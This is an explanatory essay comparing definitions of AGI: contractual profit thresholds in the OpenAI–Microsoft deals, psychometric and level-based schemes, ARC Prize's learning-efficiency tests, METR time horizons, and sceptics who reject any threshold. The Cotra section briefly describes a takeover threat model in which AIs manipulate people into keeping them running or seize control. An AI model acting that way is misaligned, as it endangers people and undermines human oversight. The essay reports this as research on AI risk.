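Microsoft made its first investment in OpenAI, of $1 billion, in July 2019. In the announcement, OpenAI (2019) said it needed a lot of money for computing power but building a product would change its focus. It would therefore license some of its "pre-AGI technologies", with Microsoft as its preferred partner for selling them. Greg Brockman told Fortune (2019) that the licensing was meant to fund the work on AGI.

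The same announcement describes AGI, without mentioning paid work, as a system that masters a field to the level of a world expert and masters more fields than any one person. This differs a lot from the contract's definition. A system with the skills of Curie, Turing and Bach, the announcement's examples, might be unable to do most of the jobs people have, and one that did most routine office work might not equal a leading expert in anything.

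The threshold of about $100 billion in profits came from a later agreement, signed in 2023. According to The Decoder's *The true definition of AGI is maximum returns*, which summarises a report by The Information, this threshold was added to the earlier definition, so systems had to both outperform people at most commercially valuable work and generate the profits.

The $100 billion was a cap on investors' returns, and nothing in the reports suggests that anyone had estimated what a general intelligence would earn. In a 2019 email that GeekWire found in court filings, Microsoft's finance chief, Amy Hood, called OpenAI's cap on profits "larger than 90% of public companies" and doubted that it was very constraining. Bloomberg's *Microsoft Targeted $92 Billion Return on Early OpenAI Investment* (2026) reports that Microsoft was aiming in early 2023 for a return of $92 billion. The profit condition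 may therefore have mainly protected investors, since OpenAI could declare AGI only once its systems could repay them about as much as they hoped for.

Fortune reports that Microsoft worried OpenAI would declare AGI too early. The October 2025 agreement added the expert panel and reduced what Microsoft could lose from such a declaration. According to OpenAI, Microsoft's rights to models and products would run through 2032 and include models developed after AGI. A verified declaration would still have ended Microsoft's exclusive rights, its revenue share and its access to OpenAI's confidential research methods, although that access would expire in 2030 anyway.

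The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft call AGI pointless, then make it the linchpin* criticised the arrangement because the companies had not published criteria for the panel or named its members. Earlier that year, Altman had called AGI "not a super useful term". Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, had said that claiming an AGI milestone for oneself was "nonsensical benchmark hacking".

In February 2026, OpenAI and Microsoft said in a joint statement, which Willison quotes, that the October terms still applied and the contractual definition of AGI hadn't changed. In April, OpenAI (2026) announced new terms under which the payments no longer depended on AGI. The new terms also capped the total OpenAI would pay Microsoft and made Microsoft's licence non-exclusive, and Microsoft stopped paying OpenAI a share of its own revenue.

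In their public explanation, the companies mention flexibility and predictability. *OpenAI and Microsoft loosen ties in revised AI deal* (The Irish Times, 2026) quotes a person familiar with Microsoft's position: "We gave up exclusivity in return for certainty." The person said Microsoft no longer had to fear that OpenAI would trigger the AGI clause. This is one side's anonymous account, but it suggests that an unpredictable declaration of AGI was a real commercial risk. Any definition of AGI open to dispute would have created the same risk, so the end of the clause doesn't count against economic definitions in particular.

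In July, Malik (2026) reported in *Microsoft Gives Up Exclusive Rights to OpenAI Models Amid Partnership Reset* that the companies had revised their partnership again. This may not have been a new agreement, though, because Microsoft had already given up those exclusive rights in the April terms.

### Why profit is a poor measure of capability

A company's profit is what customers pay it minus what it spends. Both amounts can change a great deal while the AI system stays the same.

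Suppose people earn $200 billion a year for a certain kind of work, and an AI system learns to do all of it at a running cost of $20 billion a year. If only one company has the system, it might charge $100 billion a year, make a profit of $80 billion a year and reach a threshold of $100 billion in total profit in 15 months. If five companies have equally good systems, competition might push the total annual price down to $22 billion. Each company would make $400 million a year and need 250 years to reach the threshold. Customers would be much better off in the second case, and the AI would be just as capable.

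Profit also depends on costs. The Decoder notes that at the time of The Information's report, OpenAI was losing money and didn't expect an annual profit until 2029. A company that spends everything it earns on building better systems will show little profit, even as those systems improve. Google, meanwhile, has made a fortune from advertising around its search engine, a much narrower product.

The reported wording avoids part of this problem because it required systems able to generate the profits, so OpenAI might not have needed to earn the money first. But then someone would have had to estimate future prices, costs and competition. Fletcher and Khan also ask what it means for an AI to "generate" a profit, since sales also depend on a company's staff, brand and customers. They argue that such a threshold may reward delay and vagueness, because both companies gain or lose money when one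 of them declares AGI.

A 2018 term sheet, listed in *All the evidence revealed so far in Musk v. Altman* (2026), warned OpenAI's early investors that the role of money after AGI was hard to predict. A sum of money is therefore an odd way to recognise AGI, since AGI might make money matter less.

### How falling prices change the result

Defining AGI by the share of all paid work that AI does avoids the problem of who makes the profit, but it has a problem with prices. Suppose people pay 100 for all the work in an economy, and AI takes over work worth 60. At those prices, AI does 60% of the work and passes a threshold of more than half.

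Then the price of the AI's work falls tenfold, while the amount of each kind of work stays the same. People now pay 6 for the AI's work and 40 for human work, or 46 in total. The AI's share is 6/46, about 13%, so it fails even though its abilities haven't changed.

Suppose AI does a share s of the work, measured at old prices, and the price of AI's work falls to a fraction p of what it was. AI's share at new prices is then ps/(ps + 1 − s), which is more than half only if s is greater than 1/(1 + p). After a tenfold fall in price, AI would need to do about 91% of the work at old prices to count as doing most of it at new prices.

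Higher demand could reduce this effect. If people bought ten times as much of the AI's work, they would still spend 60 on it and its share would stay at 60%. Its share would remain above half if they bought at least seven times as much. That seems possible for software or translation, but unlikely for tax returns. Human work could also become more expensive, which would lower the AI's share further.

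The usual reply is to fix the basket of work at a base year, as statisticians do to remove the effect of price changes when they compare spending over time. Anyone applying the Charter could list the work people did in 2018, with that year's amounts and pay, and ask how much of it AI can now do better. The answer in the example would stay at 60% however cheap the AI became, so a system couldn't lose its AGI status because its price fell. This method works well for measuring progress on a known set of jobs.

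A fixed basket leaves out kinds of work that didn't exist in the base year. Suppose people who no longer do the first 60 move into new jobs that AI can't do and earn 50. The basket still shows 60%, while at current prices AI accounts for 6 out of 96, or about 6%. Someone who saw only the first figure would conclude that AI does most of the work, although people are doing work the basket doesn't list. If AI does all the new work instead, the basket can understate AI's share.

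The problem grows as the basket gets older. In much of the world, a basket from 1800 would be mostly farm work, and machines now do a lot of that. Tractors don't qualify as AGI, partly because they aren't highly autonomous and each machine does only a few jobs. But the example shows that machines can do most of the work on an old list and still leave people with plenty to do.

Updating the basket every few years brings in new jobs, but also the new prices. One could instead value all work at what it would cost to hire a person to do it. This works well while some people still do the job, but once nobody does, there is no wage to observe.

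### Feasibility, adoption and physical work

People may not use AI for a job even when it could do it, so an economic definition has to specify whether it counts all the work AI could do or only the work it is used for. The examples so far have assumed that AI takes over work as soon as it can.

The Charter's "outperform" most naturally refers to feasibility, and some surveys of AI researchers explicitly specify feasibility. Feasibility is the better choice for anyone who wants a warning, because a company may have a powerful system for months before selling it. This choice also keeps laws and habits out of the definition. If a country banned AI from drafting contracts, the ban would reduce adoption without making any system less capable.

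Adoption is easier to observe than capability, and it's closer to the consequences that make an economic definition attractive. If AI could do most jobs but employers hardly used it, most workers wouldn't notice much difference. Someone who cares about wages or tax revenue might reasonably prefer to wait for actual use before calling it AGI.

Adoption can also come before ability. The invented firm might use its system to draft contracts because it's cheap, even though specialists draft them better. An adoption threshold would count this work, while a feasibility threshold with specialists as the human baseline would not. Mann's test falls between the two because an employer must decide to hire the worker, but without knowing it is an AI. This keeps prejudice against machines, and any legal or practical reasons for not hiring one, out of the decision.

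The Charter also doesn't specify whether physical work counts. Fortune's paraphrase limits the definition to "cognitive tasks", a phrase that isn't in OpenAI's wording. Suppose 60% of pay goes to work that people can do on a computer, and 40% to work that needs a body. A system that does 80% of the computer work would easily meet the definition if only that work counted, but it would fall short if physical work counted too, because it would cover only 48% of all pay.

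Leaving out physical work makes sense for someone mainly interested in intelligence, because an engineer's brilliance doesn't depend on physical strength. It fits less well with the argument that an economic definition measures what matters to people. If humans still did all the building, nursing and repairs, it would be strange to say that machines outperformed them at most economically valuable work. Many jobs also combine physical and mental work. A plumber has to find a fault before fixing it, and the customer pays for both together.

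This choice matters more as AI gets cheaper. If the 60 in the earlier example was all computer work and the 40 was all physical work, physical work would make up 87% of spending after the price of computer work fell tenfold. An AI that did every computer job would then cover 100% of paid work under a definition that counts only computer work, but 13% under one that also counts physical work.

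## Definitions that use neither time nor money

A system can lose its AGI status under an economic definition because its price falls. A definition based on task length treats two month-long tasks as equal, though they can demand very different abilities. Some researchers have therefore defined AGI without using money or working hours. They compare a system's abilities with those of people, measure how efficiently it learns, or ask whether it could keep operating without people.

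### Levels of AGI

Google DeepMind's Levels of AGI rates a system on both performance and generality. Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023), in *Position: Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI*, set a standard for each level, which a general system has to meet on most cognitive tasks:

| Level | Standard of performance |
|---|---|
| Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person |
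| Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults |
| Expert | At least the 90th percentile |
| Exceptional | At least the 99th percentile |
| Superhuman | Better than everyone |

Generality has two categories, narrow and general. The chess computer Deep Blue was Exceptional but narrow. In September 2023, Morris and colleagues rated ChatGPT an Emerging AGI because it was Competent at short essays and simple programs but not at most other tasks.

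"Levels of AGI" compares a system only with adults who have the relevant skill. For English writing, that means people who are literate and fluent in English. This makes the Competent level harder to reach than "50th percentile" suggests, because hardly anyone could match the median translator, the median programmer and the median lawyer. If the invented firm's specialists stand in for median skilled adults, its system is Competent at four of the ten tasks, so it's still Emerging overall.

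Morris and colleagues think OpenAI's Charter offers a possible way to measure AGI, but they doubt that economic value captures all of intelligence. Artistic creativity and emotional intelligence may have no well-defined price, even though creativity can sell books and emotional intelligence can help someone run a company. They also prefer to judge a system by what it can do, so it can count as AGI before anyone uses it.

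Unlike a value threshold, their definition requires a general system to be able to learn new skills and to know when to ask for help. The invented firm might pay for contracts from a system that never recognizes when a task is beyond its abilities, at least until one of those contracts goes wrong.

A scale with several levels can also include other people's definitions. Morris and colleagues place many of them at Competent and the OpenAI Charter's at Exceptional. That seems high for the Charter, which requires only that systems outperform humans at most economically valuable work and mentions no percentile.

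The definition's weak point is generality, because it doesn't specify which tasks to test or what share of them a system must be able to do. Morris and colleagues expect the share to be very high but probably below 100%, which seems to conflict with their own table, where "most" tasks are enough. They find it easier to describe how a system would fail, which is if someone finds tasks that people can typically do and the system can't. They want testers to keep adding new tasks until the remaining failures are too unusual to matter in practice.

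Three of them also worked on a later framework, *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), which replaces the open list of tasks with ten cognitive faculties. Eight are perception, generation, attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (monitoring one's own thinking) and executive functions such as planning. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine several of these. Testers would give private, independently checked tests of each faculty to the system and to a representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education, with the same instructions and tools. The resulting profile would show the percentage of people the system outperforms in each faculty.

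Burnell and colleagues don't say what profile would count as AGI. They would want further scrutiny even for a system at the 99th percentile in all ten faculties, because no practical sample captures everything people can do. They also don't publish a profile of any real system. They say good tests are largely missing for metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition.

### The psychometric definition

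*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) counts an AI as AGI if its mental abilities are at least as broad and as strong as a well-educated adult's. The paper takes its list of abilities from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory of human intelligence, which psychologists developed over decades by studying which test scores tend to rise and fall together across people. It gives scores out of 100%, with each of ten domains contributing up to 10%, and the pass mark for AGI is 100%.

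| Domain | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | 4% | 10% |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | 2% | 4% |
| Long-term memory storage | 0% | 0% |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4% | 4% |
| Visual processing | 0% | 4% |
| Auditory processing | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | 3% | 3% |
| **Total** | **27%** | **57%** |

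A threshold based on time or value might reveal that a system fails at long projects, but a profile can suggest why, as the zeros for memory storage show. The memory storage tests include recalling a grocery list from an earlier conversation and formatting a balance sheet to a standard discussed earlier in the week. If the invented firm's system can't remember what a supplier agreed to last week, giving it better reasoning won't fix the negotiation.

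Hendrycks and colleagues say their definition is about "human-level AI, not economy-level AI". They test abilities that well-educated people often have, and leave out specialised know-how that the economy pays for. They also say the score doesn't directly predict automation. A system could therefore score 100% and still need training to do most jobs, while one with a much lower score could already do a lot of paid work.

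The equal weights affect how close a system appears to be to passing, but not whether it passes, because that requires full marks. A system with no marks for memory storage and full marks elsewhere would score 90%, but the last 10% could take a year or several decades. Each domain is also capped, so GPT-5's successors can't score higher than it did in mathematics, however many research problems they solve. The cap is sensible for a definition that requires breadth, but it makes the total a poor measure of recent progress. The scores are also old, as the project page of Hendrycks and colleagues still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5 in August 2026.

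It isn't clear that all well-educated adults would pass. The tests include calculus, which many people have forgotten, and judging musical patterns, which some people can't do. Burnell and colleagues list this work among several efforts that lack robust comparisons with human performance. Without such a comparison, a score of 100% represents what an educated person might be able to do, rather than a level that researchers have measured in people.

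Another objection is that tests made for people may measure something different in machines, as Morris and colleagues had already warned. A person who can't form new memories has a severe disability, but an AI system might compensate by searching its own records. The firm wouldn't care how the system found last week's agreement. Hendrycks and colleagues test abilities separately because a system can sometimes complete a broad task by working around a weakness. This makes sense if the workaround is likely to fail on other tasks, but less so if it is reliable. Byrnes expects such failures when a model relies on notes that it wrote but can't understand.

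### Efficiency at learning new skills

François Chollet, the computer scientist who created the first ARC test in 2019, defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills. His measure accounts for what the system knew beforehand, how much experience it needed, and how far the new tasks differ from what it had seen. He thinks performance on known tasks is the wrong thing to measure. According to *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026), he argues that benchmarks measure skill, which developers can produce with enough training data.

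Suppose two systems each reconcile 90% of a firm's invoices correctly, but one learned the job from ten examples and the other from ten million. They have the same time horizon on this task and do work of the same value. When the firm switches to new accounting software, the first system adapts in an afternoon and the second needs a new training run. Chollet's measure of how efficiently a system learns would have shown this difference before the switch. It also deals better with new kinds of jobs, which a fixed set of past work leaves out.

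ARC Prize builds on this idea by defining AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. In ARC-AGI-3, efficiency means using few actions to solve an unfamiliar environment. Before launching the test, ARC Prize had about 500 members of the public try it, without selecting them for skill at puzzles. For each level, the human baseline is the median number of actions among players who completed it.

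GPT-6 Astra scored near the top of this scale in September 2026. With the adapter that preserves OpenAI's reasoning state, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. ARC Prize had expected humans to remain more efficient in their actions than AI even after AI could solve the environments. That expectation was wrong, which suggests the test measured something people in the field were unsure about.

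The size of Astra's improvement over earlier models depends on the harness. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) gives the record in July as 30.16%. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports compared Astra's 99.9% with 7.8% for OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, although the 7.8% came from the Standard harness. Astra scored 62.7% on that harness, so a fair comparison still shows a very large jump. Astra's 62.7% and 99.9% also come from different reasoning settings. At the "high" setting, which produced the 99.9%, Astra scored 54.8% on the Standard harness, so the adapter added about 45 percentage points.

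OpenAI had complained about the Standard harness before Astra's launch. In *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), it described how GPT-5.6 was affected by retaining the model's reasoning and compacting long conversations to fit in its memory. According to The Decoder, Chollet considers such settings fair if the provider didn't develop them for the test and offers them to all users of its API, but he would rule out a harness built for the benchmark.

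The adapter is arguably closer to how people play, since they don't forget their reasoning between moves. But ARC Prize thinks a future AGI should be able to manage with the Standard harness, where the model has to decide which notes to keep. The disagreement is partly about whether memory software is part of the system being tested. Burnell and colleagues would test the whole system, including its built-in tools, but they concede that this is like saying a person becomes more intelligent when handed a calculator.

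Other developers soon reported similar scores. ARC Prize's *Results* page lists 97.46% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon in October 2026. For November, it lists 97.72% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, 99.09% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 100.00% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2. The page gives a single figure for each model, so comparing these scores with Astra's 62.7% would be risky.

A model's score on one test of learning can be a poor guide to its score on the next. The same page reports that Inkling 2 Small, a model from Thinking Machines, scored 96.5% on ARC-AGI-1 and 81.7% on ARC-AGI-2 but only 2.55% on ARC-AGI-3. Ben Recht, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, had made a similar criticism of the original test in Science News' *As AI advances, the meaning of artificial general intelligence remains murky*. "There's nothing about ARC that's general," he said. "It's so specific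 and weird."

ARC Prize didn't call Astra AGI. It noted that the environments have fixed rules and closed-ended goals, unlike the real world, and its co-founder Mike Knoop wrote that "we lack evidence to call this AGI yet", as TNW reports. ARC Prize's own definition supports this decision, because it covers any skill a human can acquire and ARC-AGI-3 tests only a few. The score also counts actions but not earlier training, which Chollet's definition takes into account. A model like Astra has read far more than any human player before its first move. ARC Prize tries to limit this advantage by building environments that require only basic concepts.

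Under ARC Prize's definition, AI reaches AGI when there is no skill that people learn more efficiently than it does. ARC Prize prepares a harder test whenever AI passes the last one, and each test measures part of the remaining gap between AI and AGI. A critic could call this moving the goalposts, but ARC Prize says openly that it designs the series to evolve. No single score can show that the gap has closed, so the definition is useful to researchers looking for weaknesses but difficult for anyone who has to name a date for AGI.

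### A population that needs no people

In early 2026, Ajeya Cotra proposed a milestone that doesn't involve testing individual abilities. Her post in the newsletter Planned Obsolescence followed a dispute with Dean Ball, a writer on AI policy and former White House adviser. According to Cotra, Ball had claimed that Claude Opus 4.5 was basically AGI, or at least met OpenAI's definition. She disagreed, as did many others who worry about AI risk.

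Cotra's counterexample was that Opus 4.5 couldn't run a vending machine at a profit. One failure doesn't prove Ball wrong, since the Charter's definition covers only "most" valuable work. Cotra's stronger argument is that AI agents lag behind people in learning on the job and in flexible long-term memory. These weaknesses would affect a large share of jobs. Ball could still be right on a looser reading of the Charter, for example if "work" means short tasks on a computer. Cotra wasn't very interested in winning this argument, and she tries to avoid the term AGI because it "practically begs to be watered down".

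Her alternative is a completely self-sufficient AI population. It consists of AI systems and all the infrastructure they depend on, such as chips, power plants and robots. The population is self-sufficient if the AIs could make more copies of themselves indefinitely even if every human suddenly died. At first they might make room for copies by running more efficiently on existing chips. Eventually they would have to mine quartz, make silicon wafers and chips, and build new power sources. They would also need to repair everything that wears out, invent replacements for scarce materials and protect themselves from events such as geomagnetic storms.

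AI could meet a threshold based on paid work and still depend on people in this way. If only people could repair power plants, AI that did 90% of the work in the economy would still stop running within weeks without them. Cotra chose the milestone because she studies whether AI systems could take over the world, and AIs that killed everyone before becoming self-sufficient would also destroy themselves. She warns against waiting for the milestone before taking precautions, since AIs might manipulate people into keeping them running, or take control while still relying on people for physical work.

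The milestone depends on how people use AI as well as on what it can do. If companies kept human workers in power plants that robots could run, an AI population might not be self-sufficient even though it had the necessary abilities. Morris and colleagues would see this dependence as a reason to reject the milestone as a definition of AGI, while Cotra considers it an advantage. She expects AI companies and their suppliers to automate their own production within a couple of years of being able to, and says that anyone who doubts this has a real disagreement with her about the future.

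Cotra thinks such a population might exist within five years and more likely than not will within ten. Nobody can directly test whether a population qualifies, because that would require removing all the humans. Cotra also expects an ambiguous period in which AIs do most of the research, many robots are at work and it's unclear whether the few remaining human workers are replaceable. Partial tests seem possible, though. A company could try to run a chip factory and its power supply for a year without letting anyone inside, and count how often it had to break the rule. We would learn something about independence from people but less about general intelligence, since bacteria already copy themselves without our help.

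### The case against any threshold

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University who see AI as a "normal technology", think all these proposals share the same mistake. In their 2025 essay *AGI is not a milestone*, they argue that no level of capability will suddenly transform the economy, because businesses first have to develop products, retrain staff and reorganise their work, which takes years or decades. A company or a government would therefore learn little about what to do next from an announcement of AGI. They also argue that a system's effects depend on the environment people deploy it in, so we could recognise a transformative system only in retrospect.

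Others have made parts of the same argument. Recht told Science News in 2025, "I don't think it matters whether or not they're artificially generally intelligent." By then, AI had helped scientists search for new drugs and disrupted exams in schools, though people did not agree on how close AGI was. The cost of each task may matter more to users than general intelligence. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) also treats generality as insufficient for broad social change, which requires a technology to keep improving, spread through the economy and lead to complementary innovations.

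This is a good argument against expecting the economy to change on the day a system passes a test. It is weaker for harms that don't require wide adoption, such as an attack with a biological weapon. It is also weaker if AI speeds up AI research, because only a few companies would have to adopt it. Cotra and the two Princeton researchers disagree most sharply about this last case. She doubts that regulation, culture or physical bottlenecks would hold up the AI industry for long, while they expect adoption to be slow because organisations change slowly. Evidence from hospitals or law firms won't settle the disagreement, since AI companies have unusually strong reasons to automate their own work.

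In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026), Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, including the AI pioneer Yann LeCun, object to the word "general". They argue that evolution specialised humans for survival, and that people overlook this because they can't see their own blind spots. They point out that computers easily beat Magnus Carlsen, who may be the best chess player in history, and conclude that humans are bad at chess. They also cite the "no free lunch" theorem, a mathematical result that no single learning method works best on every problem.

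Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and Elon Musk have replied that this argument confuses general intelligence with universal intelligence. In their view, a brain is general because it could learn anything computable if it had enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues answer that real people have limited time, memory and attention, and can handle only a tiny part of all possible problems. That seems true, but most people who want to know when AGI will arrive care about the range of things humans do, not all possible problems. If "general" is the wrong word for that range, we can rename the threshold without changing what it requires.

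Goldfeder and colleagues propose superhuman adaptable intelligence (SAI) instead. An SAI can learn to exceed humans at anything important that humans can do, and can also do useful things that humans can't. They say a good definition must be feasible, consistent and assessable, and they reject the Charter's definition as impossible to assess because the set of tasks keeps growing. Their table of failed definitions includes the Charter's wording twice. One entry wrongly credits it to Morris and colleagues, who only quoted it, and rejects it as inconsistent because it covers only work of economic value.

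The SAI proposal has some of the same problems. Somebody has to decide what is "important", and that list will grow too. The proposal calls speed of adaptation a clear metric, but a tester still has to choose what the system should adapt to. Astra needed fewer actions than people to adapt to ARC-AGI-3's environments, but this didn't settle whether it could adapt to everything else. SAI is also a threshold, and a higher one than most definitions of AGI, so the proposal is better read as a case for changing the target than for dropping it.

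### AGI relative to a set of tasks

In *The Relativity of AGI*, Majumdar (2026) states the objection about tasks mathematically. He writes a claim of AGI as AGI(A | T, μ, Π, B), where A is the system, T is the family of tasks, μ describes how often each task comes up, Π measures performance, and B is the budget of time, computing power and other resources. Majumdar argues that a claim that omits any of these is undefined, rather than false. One simple measure of generality is then average performance, weighted by each task's frequency under μ.

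The average success rate of the invented firm's system depends heavily on μ. It is about 73% if all ten tasks are equally common, and 98% if the staff sort emails 250 times a year and do everything else once. If every hour of a specialist's work counts equally, it falls to 29%, because the system usually fails at the two longest tasks.

Majumdar also claims to prove that a tiny change in the tasks can make a system stop counting as AGI. Suppose AGI requires a success rate of at least 60% on 80% of the work. When all ten tasks are equally common, the firm's system just passes, since it reaches 60% on eight of them. If the warehouse move becomes slightly more common, the system fails, but only because it had no margin. If the rule required that success rate on only 70% of the work, shifting less than ten percentage points of the work from some tasks to others couldn't make the system fail.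 It would be more worrying if a small change to the tasks themselves, such as rewording the instructions, made performance collapse, and each system has to be tested for that.

His last result is that no computer program can certify AGI without any false positives or false negatives. Similar limits apply to ordinary software, since no program can determine for every other program whether it will eventually stop, but engineers still test software and accept some risk. The result does count against any claim that a system has proved its own generality.

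Majumdar's framework therefore supports careful thresholds more than it undermines them. Someone who states the tasks, their frequencies, the performance measure and the budget makes a claim that others can test. They still have to explain why those tasks are the right ones, which can't be shown mathematically.

### Why institutions still need decision points

Institutions have to act at particular moments, even if intelligence has no natural dividing line. A regulator has to decide which systems need a licence, and a company when to add security. Countries set a minimum driving age although nobody becomes a safe driver overnight. Morris and colleagues compare levels of AGI to the levels of driving automation, and hope that each level of AGI will come with its own tests and known risks. Burnell and colleagues worry that vague claims about AGI make responsible governance harder.

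This reply shows that institutions need thresholds, but not that any threshold has to be called AGI. Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, which Morris and colleagues discuss, linked safety measures to specific dangerous capabilities. A company can apply a rule about biological weapons without deciding whether its system is generally intelligent. Narayanan and Kapoor's objection has little force against a threshold like this, because people know what to do when a system crosses it.

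A broader threshold is more useful when a decision depends on many abilities together, such as planning for large job losses or for AI systems that no longer need human workers. The proposals differ in how clearly they say when such a threshold has been crossed:

| Proposal | Unit of achievement | Human reference | What would count as passing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Levels of AGI, Competent level | Performance on cognitive tasks | Median adult with the skill for each task | Reaching the median on most tasks; the task list and exact share remain open |
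| Burnell and colleagues' profile | Percentile in each of ten faculties | Representative adults with upper secondary education | No pass mark |
| Psychometric definition | Score across ten domains | Well-educated adult | 100% |
| ARC Prize's definition | Efficiency at learning new skills | Human learners | Acquiring any skill a human can, as efficiently |
| Self-sufficient AI population | Survival and growth without people | None | AIs could copy themselves indefinitely if every human died |
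| Superhuman adaptable intelligence | Ability to learn important tasks, and speed of learning | Human performance on those tasks | Learning to exceed humans at anything important they can do, and filling gaps in human skills |

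## Does task length measure one general ability?

A definition such as Ngo's depends on task length being a fair guide to difficulty. If month-long tasks are about equally hard for AI whatever they involve, one number can describe a system's general ability. Otherwise, a system has a different time horizon for each kind of work, and it's unclear which should determine whether it is AGI. Most of the evidence on this comes from METR.

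### How METR measures a time horizon

METR begins by collecting tasks of very different lengths. The original study, by Kwa and colleagues, combined three suites totaling 170 tasks. The shortest 66, such as choosing which of four files is most likely to contain a password, take between 1 and 30 seconds. Another 97, from a suite called HCAST, take between a minute and 30 hours and mostly involve software, machine learning or cybersecurity. In one, which takes people 56 minutes, the programmer writes a script that converts data from one format to another and has to infer the rules from examples. The last seven, from a suite called RE-Bench, are research problems in machine learning, and each counts as eight hours long.

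METR then has professionals with relevant experience attempt each task with the same instructions as the AI, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times as the task's length. If one person needs one hour and another needs four, the task counts as two hours long. These people don't know the projects, so they often take much longer than someone who does. Where METR has no usable times, it relies on an expert's estimate. According to the statisticians Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, this is the case for 29% of the 228 tasks in METR's enlarged suite.

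Next, each AI system attempts every task several times, usually eight. It works inside a scaffold, which is software that lets it run commands and see the results. A program scores each attempt, and METR converts the score into a pass or a fail.

Finally, METR fits a curve to each system's results:

p = σ(β(log h − log t)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x))

Here p is the probability that the system completes a task, t is how long the task takes a human, and β describes how steeply p falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the expression in brackets is zero and p is one half, so h is the 50% time horizon. METR chooses the values of h and β that best fit the system's results. It gives less weight to tasks that closely resemble one another, so that a large group of, say, crossword tasks doesn't dominate the result.

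Fitting this curve to the invented firm's ten tasks, with specialists' times as t, gives a 50% horizon of about 17 hours. The system completed the 20-hour customer survey 60% of the time, but its poor results on the negotiation and the warehouse move lower the fitted horizon.

At a model's 50% horizon, its success rate on individual tasks can be far above or below 50%. METR gives the example of GPT-5, whose horizon was about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Running it again would have helped with only some of the tasks it failed.

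### Horizons at higher reliability levels

The same curve gives a horizon for any reliability level. Writing σ out in full gives p = 1/(1 + (t/h)^β), so (t/h)^β = 1/p − 1. Solving for t gives the task length at which the curve predicts success with probability p:

t = h(1/p − 1)^(1/β)

Suppose h is 60 minutes and β is 1. At 80% reliability, 1/p − 1 is 0.25, so the horizon is 15 minutes. At 99%, 1/p − 1 is 1/99, and the horizon is only about 36 seconds. The result depends heavily on β:

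| Reliability level | β = 0.5 | β = 1 | β = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 60 minutes | 60 minutes | 60 minutes |
| 80% | 3.75 minutes | 15 minutes | 30 minutes |
| 99% | 0.4 seconds | 36 seconds | 6 minutes |

The 80% horizons in the table differ by a factor of eight, and the 99% horizons by a factor of nearly 1,000. The four- to sixfold gap between METR's early 50% and 80% horizons corresponds to a β between about 0.8 and 1.

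The 99% figure is an unreliable extrapolation. The curve has only two parameters, so METR can't fit its upper end separately. Better results on very long tasks can flatten the curve and lower the 80% horizon, even if the system hasn't got worse at anything.

Failures on easy tasks cause a similar problem. The curve predicts almost certain success on very short tasks, but real systems occasionally fail them, and a few such failures flatten the whole curve. To test this, METR took Claude Opus 4.6's results and counted every failure on tasks shorter than 15 minutes as a success. The 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the results had improved, while the 80% horizon almost doubled, to over two hours.

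METR's original fit for Opus 4.6 implies an 80% horizon of about 70 minutes and a β of about 0.6. With these values, the formula gives a 99% horizon of about 19 seconds. The system in the table has a longer 99% horizon, 36 seconds, even though its 50% horizon is one-twelfth of Opus 4.6's. It would be strange to conclude from this that Opus 4.6 is less reliable.

According to METR, measuring a 99% horizon properly would require about 300 highly diverse tasks in each band of task lengths, and almost none of them could contain errors. If 2% of the tasks were broken, no system could score above 98%, so every system's 99% horizon would be zero.

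### Evidence that length predicts difficulty

On METR's tasks, length predicts difficulty well. The average success rate across models falls steadily as the logarithm of task length rises, and length accounts for about 80% of the variation in that rate. Kwa and colleagues could therefore place GPT-2, with a horizon of 2 seconds, on the same scale as OpenAI's o3, with a horizon of 110 minutes. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* explains that a shared scale is useful because most benchmarks quickly become too easy, and scores on their harder replacements can't be compared with the old ones.

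Different models tend to succeed at the same tasks, with an average correlation of about 0.73 between them. We would expect this if the tasks mostly drew on one ability that some models have more of, but also if developers trained their models on similar data in similar ways. Nearly all the tasks involve software or research, so the correlation can't show that a model good at programming will also be good at law.

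Kwa and colleagues checked whether the trend depended on their tasks being unusually tidy. They scored the longer tasks, those from HCAST and RE-Bench, for "messiness" by counting how many of 16 features of difficult real-world work each had. The features include novelty, limited resources, real-time coordination and mistakes that can't be undone. The messier tasks were harder, but between January 2023 and May 2025, success rates on tasks shorter than an hour rose by 40 percentage points in both the messier and the tidier group.

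Nguyen and Fithian's reanalysis partly supports task length as a measure. They estimated how hard each task was for AI without assuming that difficulty rises evenly with the logarithm of human time. Human time predicted difficulty well overall, but difficulty hardly increased between tasks that take people 2 minutes and tasks that take them 30. Going from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. This suggests time horizons are better for ranking systems than for measuring how far apart they are.

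### Equal lengths, unequal difficulty

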